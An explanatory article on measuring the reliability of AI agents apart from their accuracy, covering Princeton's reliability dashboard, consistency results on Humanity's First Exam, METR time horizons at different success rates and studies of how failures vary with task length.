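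The weighting can produce rankings that few users would accept. On GAIA, one agent that answered 25.7% of the questions correctly has an overall reliability of 0.82, while GPT-5.5, which answered 62.8% correctly, has 0.79. The less accurate agent scores 0.80 on consistency, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require minimum scores for consistency and safety before deploying an agent. Unless companies also require a minimum accuracy, they could accept an agent that fails about 74% of its tasks and reject one that fails about 37%.

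The reviewer wanted more guidance on choosing the weights, since a bank and a research team would care about different failures, and warned that related measures may count the same strength twice. Rabanser and colleagues agree that the choices are subjective and recommend looking at the individual scores. In their essay for general readers, they add that they chose the measures before running any experiments, so that their expectations about slow progress couldn't influence the choice. This rules out one kind of bias, but they also write that they designed the measures so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically produce higher reliability. A slower rise in reliability therefore partly results from that design.

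### The trend across releases

Rabanser and colleagues report moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. They suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Gains in accuracy and reliability are hard to compare because their scales differ. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the 15 agents' overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, while their accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. One solution is to measure how much of the distance to a perfect score each gain removed. This also fits the essay's prediction that going from 90% to 99% reliability will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. The table compares two of Google's cheaper models, released 13 months apart.

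| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |
| Share of shortfall removed | 61% | 38% | 53% | 50% |

On GAIA, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy. On τ-bench, the two improved at almost the same rate, although more than half of the gain in reliability came from the Brier score and therefore from accuracy. This comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, so it can't overturn a trend across 15 models, but it shows that whether the improvements look "small" depends partly on the choice of scale.

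In the dashboard's averages, the more accurate agents were nearly always more reliable, although the paper describes a disconnect between progress in capability and in reliability. Accuracy has a correlation of about 0.92 with overall reliability and 0.54 with consistency alone. But ten extra points of accuracy go with only about 0.03 more reliability. The correlation with consistency is more informative because the Brier score doesn't contribute to consistency.

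In their essay on the preprint's 14 models, Rabanser and colleagues note that extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think each further reduction in failures will be as hard as the last. They also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task accounts for almost four points of accuracy, so small differences between neighbouring models there mean very little.

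The results are also getting old. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* page says the group has paused updates to its accuracy leaderboard to focus on reliability, but in late November 2026 the reliability dashboard still listed the same 15 models, none newer than May. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose answers to repeated questions in Humanity's First Exam almost never varied, isn't among them. The exam's questions were short, easy and answered without tools, so it can't show whether newer models have become equally consistent when browsing the web or changing a customer's booking.

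## How reliability changes the account of progress

Researchers disagree about whether assistants become more reliable as they become more capable. The Princeton results support the view that reliability lags behind capability and needs separate work. Others think reliability follows from capability after a delay, so people who find today's assistants too erratic mostly need to wait. Each view fits some of the evidence, partly because the same improvement can look very large on one measure of reliability and almost invisible on another.

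### More right answers and more wrong ones

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues presented an early version of the lag view in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open scientific project BLOOM. The tasks included adding numbers, unscrambling words and answering science questions, and the researchers worded each kind in 15 ways. They sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which covers refusals, evasions and text that doesn't answer the question.

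Models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than models without that training. They also gave more incorrect answers because they avoided far fewer questions, with GPT-4 avoiding hardly any.

Whether a more accurate model is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose an older model gets 40% of questions right and 30% wrong and leaves the other 30% unanswered, while its successor gets 60% right and 40% wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer −1, the average value per question to someone who never checks the answers rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If a wrong answer is worth −9, the average falls from −2.3 to −3.0. Neither model would then be worth using unchecked, but the more accurate one would do more harm.

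People couldn't make up for the models' wrong answers by checking them. When Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge the models' replies, the participants often accepted incorrect ones, except on easy additions and some word puzzles, where checking is simple. Sticking to easy questions wouldn't have kept people safe either, because the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, however low. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

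The paper's title is broader than its results, because the instruction-trained models also became less sensitive to wording, which makes them more robust by the definitions used here. Much of the raw models' avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than real caution. Such text is harmless, but a developer wouldn't want to preserve it.

The study also left out models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar faults in newer models, including o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Because they selected only failures, the examples show that the faults persisted but not how common the faults were.

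### Whether reliability is redundant

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the rival view in an appendix. They accept that a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, and would be perfectly calibrated if it always claimed certainty. They compare this to fairness, since a classifier that never makes mistakes can't make more of them for one group than for another. But they call the argument "practically vacuous", because agents are still far from perfect on realistic benchmarks and researchers keep writing harder ones. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as assistants A and B did in the first section.

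This is a good reply to the claim that accuracy already fully measures reliability, but a weaker one to the claim that reliability will follow later. A company's expense reports don't get harder when benchmarks do, so an assistant's accuracy on them can approach 100% while its scores on the newest benchmark remain low. But people tend to hand over harder work as assistants improve. Kelly and colleagues expect the range of tasks people consider basic to keep growing and eventually include difficult mathematics and programming.

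How close to perfect an assistant has to be also depends on how often someone uses it. In the first section's example, with an average success rate of 90%, pass^4 could be anywhere from 65.6% to 90%. With an average of 99%, the range is only 96.1% to 99%, so knowing the accuracy is nearly enough. Over a hundred runs, however, the same 99% average is compatible with anything from a 37% to a 99% chance that every run succeeds. Someone who repeats a task every working day would still need to know how the failures are distributed.

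### Recent upgrades on Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam gives models easy questions several times and in several versions. It includes some models and their direct successors, and the table compares two such pairs at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer right | 96.8% | 97.8% | 85.7% | 93.4% |
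| Same prompt, at least 1 of 4 right | 98.0% | 97.9% | 89.9% | 95.3% |
| Same prompt, 4 of 4 right | 94.9% | 97.5% | 80.7% | 91.5% |
| Whole family, 16 of 16 right | 83.4% | 92.4% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| Outcome consistency by the Princeton formula | 0.97 | over 0.99 | about 0.92 | about 0.97 |

The last row is an estimate from the exam's published scores. With six runs per prompt, 1 minus the Princeton score is between 0.83 and 1 times the gap between the second and third rows.

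GPT-6.2 Astra is a minor upgrade when judged by single answers, but it fails less than half as often as its predecessor when judged by whole families. The share of prompts it could solve at least some of the time didn't rise (second row), so essentially all of the improvement was in consistency. Claude Fable 5.2 improved in both respects. Only a little of its gain came from refusing less often, since its score on whole families would still rise from 54.7% to 76.9% if refusals and other missing answers were counted as correct.

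The same upgrades look small under the Princeton formula, with outcome consistency rising by about 0.03 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.05 for Claude Fable 5.2. Outcome consistency counts for only a ninth of Princeton's overall reliability score, so Fable's improvement would add less than 0.01 to it. The Princeton dashboard would therefore show almost no change from an upgrade that raised the exam score by 24 percentage points.

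A score that requires all 16 answers to be right exaggerates progress at some stages and hides it at others. If errors were independent, raising the single-answer success rate from 50% to 60% would leave the 16-answer score below 0.1%, while raising it from 90% to 95% would lift the score from 19% to 44%. A model that improved steadily would seem stuck for a long time and then appear to make a breakthrough.

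Comparing upgrades by the share of failures each one removed avoids some of this distortion. The last column measures inconsistency as the reliability gap on single prompts.

| Upgrade | Fall in wrong or missing single answers | Fall in failed families | Fall in reliability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 31% | 54% | 87% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol | 31% | 37% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | 54% | 48% | 59% |
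| Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 20% | 22% | 32% |

In all four upgrades, inconsistency fell faster than the overall failure rate. This is evidence against a general lag, at least on short questions without tools. It isn't conclusive, because the percentages come from small numbers of failures and the 95% intervals for the family scores overlap slightly for the two Astra models, though not for the two Fable models.

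The Princeton trend comes from agents that browse the web and change bookings, tasks that can go wrong in many more ways. It also ends with models from May 2026, while both Astra models and both Fable models came out after July. The difference between the two results could reflect the tasks, the dates or the formulas. Running the newer models on the Princeton tasks would separate the effect of the tasks from that of the dates.

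An upgrade can also help some users and not others. At the lowest reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 74.3% on whole families, compared with 80.9% for the older GPT-6 Astra. That difference could be chance, but it gives no sign of the improvement seen at high effort. The new model also did less than a quarter as much reasoning as the old one at this setting. Claude Fable, by contrast, roughly doubled its score at low effort, from 32.4% to 65.5%.

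Rankings can change even more when a model sometimes fails to complete a task. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of 12 models as tools for medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several models that looked excellent in one run failed outright in another, so a conventional single-run test could have ranked them among the best.

### Time horizons at different success rates

METR, which evaluates AI agents, measures progress by the length of task they can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people, and has each agent attempt it several times. METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve it fits to the results:

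p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Both horizons measure task difficulty, not how long an agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people.

METR's original chart used the 50% horizon as its headline figure, which measures capability as the term is used here. A 50% success rate is fine for someone who can recognise a good result and try again, but the 99% horizon is more relevant to someone who needs the agent to be right 99% of the time.

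Toby Ord's model offers a simple way to estimate it. If an agent has a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person, its success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), where T is the 50% horizon. The horizon for any other success rate p is then

T × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The last column shows how long each horizon would take to reach 10 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months.

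| Required success rate | Time horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | none |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 10 months |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 34 months |

Under this model, every horizon doubles when the failure rate per minute halves, so both views of progress are partly right. Reliability follows from capability, and someone who needs 99% success on today's 10-hour tasks will get it in a little under two years. But the 99% horizon never catches up with the 50% horizon, because both grow at the same rate, and the gap between them in hours widens. When the 50% horizon reaches 100 hours, the 99% horizon is only 87 minutes.

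The doubling time comes from Faisal's article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which covers METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Ord's model implies horizons of about 13 hours at 80% reliability and 35 minutes at 99%.

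### Testing the constant failure rate

Earlier METR results include 80% horizons, which allow a direct check. A forum post by tdko gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5 as of GPT-5's release in 2025, and METR's post on modelling gives those for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min |
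| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 hour | 3 h 51 min |

All three 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon also grew from about 5 to about 11, so the 80% horizon increased more slowly. Taken at face value, this supports the lag view.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, however, depends heavily on METR's choice of curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The ratio fell from about 11 to a little over 4, not far from the 3.1 that Ord's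 model predicts.

METR also tested which curves best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A curve with the same β for every model did best. If β is the same, the ratio between the horizons stays constant, so they all grow at the same rate. A Weibull curve, which includes Ord's constant rate as a special case but also allows the rate to rise or fall, did about as well as METR's usual curve. The data therefore don't establish that the 80% horizon is falling behind.

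Most of METR's uncertainty comes from having too few tasks, not from the choice of curve. The suite behind these figures had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the horizons could often be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Graders can also be too generous on long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

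METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons because those two trends are similar. That may be right, but the current level of the 99% horizon is very uncertain. For GPT-5, Ord's model gives two minutes. METR's usual curve gives about 29 seconds when drawn through both of GPT-5's published horizons, and a Weibull curve through the same two points gives about 14 seconds.

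If agents keep making mistakes on easy tasks, their reliability could stop following capability at the highest levels. One of METR's alternative curves caps the chance of success at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one in 100. An agent with such a cap has no 99.9% horizon, however long its 50% horizon becomes. This is one reason to take Humanity's First Exam seriously even though its questions are simple.

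### Differences between tasks of the same length

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that the agent can reliably do half of all two-hour tasks and fails the rest, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR found that GPT-5 was in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

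Ord's model doesn't describe individual tasks well. METR typically runs each task at least six times. With a constant failure rate, GPT-5 would have had the same result in all six runs on fewer than one task in ten, but it did so on about two-thirds. Some users are better served than the 50% figure suggests, because GPT-5 was already dependable on a third of these tasks. A user who could identify them could rely on GPT-5 for them without waiting for the 99% horizon to reach two hours.

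Human working time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. An agent can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

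This affects the comparison between success rates. A model's 99% horizon might rise quickly through the easy range from two to 30 minutes while its 50% horizon rises slowly through tasks that take many hours. Reliability would then seem to be catching up, but only because the two horizons were at different points on the scale.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) found in *Beyond pass@1* that the effect of task length also depends on the kind of work. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing that would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two sets of supporting software, which produced 23,392 completed runs. Agents could earn partial credit on a task.

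In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it barely moved, from 0.74 to 0.71. If failure depended only on human working time, the scores in both kinds of work should have declined at a similar rate. An office that mainly processes documents would learn little from a horizon measured on software. (Partial credit falls more slowly than the success rate, so these scores can't be converted into time horizons.)

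Khanal and colleagues argue that capability and reliability "diverge systematically" as tasks get longer. Models that did well on medium-length tasks could rank several places lower on very long ones, so a test using only short tasks could lead a company to choose the wrong model. This strongly supports testing agents on tasks as long as the ones they will do.

Some of Khanal and colleagues' other evidence for a divergence is harder to interpret. They divided the variation in a model's success rate across long tasks by the variation across short ones. This ratio was at least 2.37 for the stronger models and at most 1.26 for the middle group. But a model that solves nearly every short task and half the long ones will have a high ratio because it does so well on the short tasks, while a weak model that fails nearly everything will have a low one. They therefore treat a high ratio as a sign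 of capability, not instability.

The researchers also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent suddenly starts switching between tools without an apparent plan. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious strategies. Adding a memory of earlier steps didn't help any of the ten models on long tasks and made some worse.

### Work that is hard to check

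Time horizons and all-runs-correct scores need a grader that can distinguish success from failure, so they cover only part of what people want from assistants. METR's November update added tasks that require more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR would learn little about reliability from repeating such tasks until models succeeded at least occasionally.

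### What developers publish

Developers could make it easier to compare models' reliability by publishing all-runs-correct scores with each new model. In 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues described single-run scores as still standard in model releases, and Kelly and colleagues say that few leading benchmarks measure consistency across runs. Exceptions include OpenAI's HealthBench, which reports the worst of several answers, and Google's Humanity's First Exam, on which the company's own flagship model, Gemini 4 Carbon, finished fifth. Still, a research paper that compares 18 models is different from a developer routinely reporting the figure for each release.

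Reporting reliability does not always require paying for more tests. METR already repeats every task and makes its raw data public, so other researchers can calculate how often an agent succeeds on every attempt at a task. A developer that runs a benchmark several times to get a more precise average could publish pass^k next to pass@1 using the same results.
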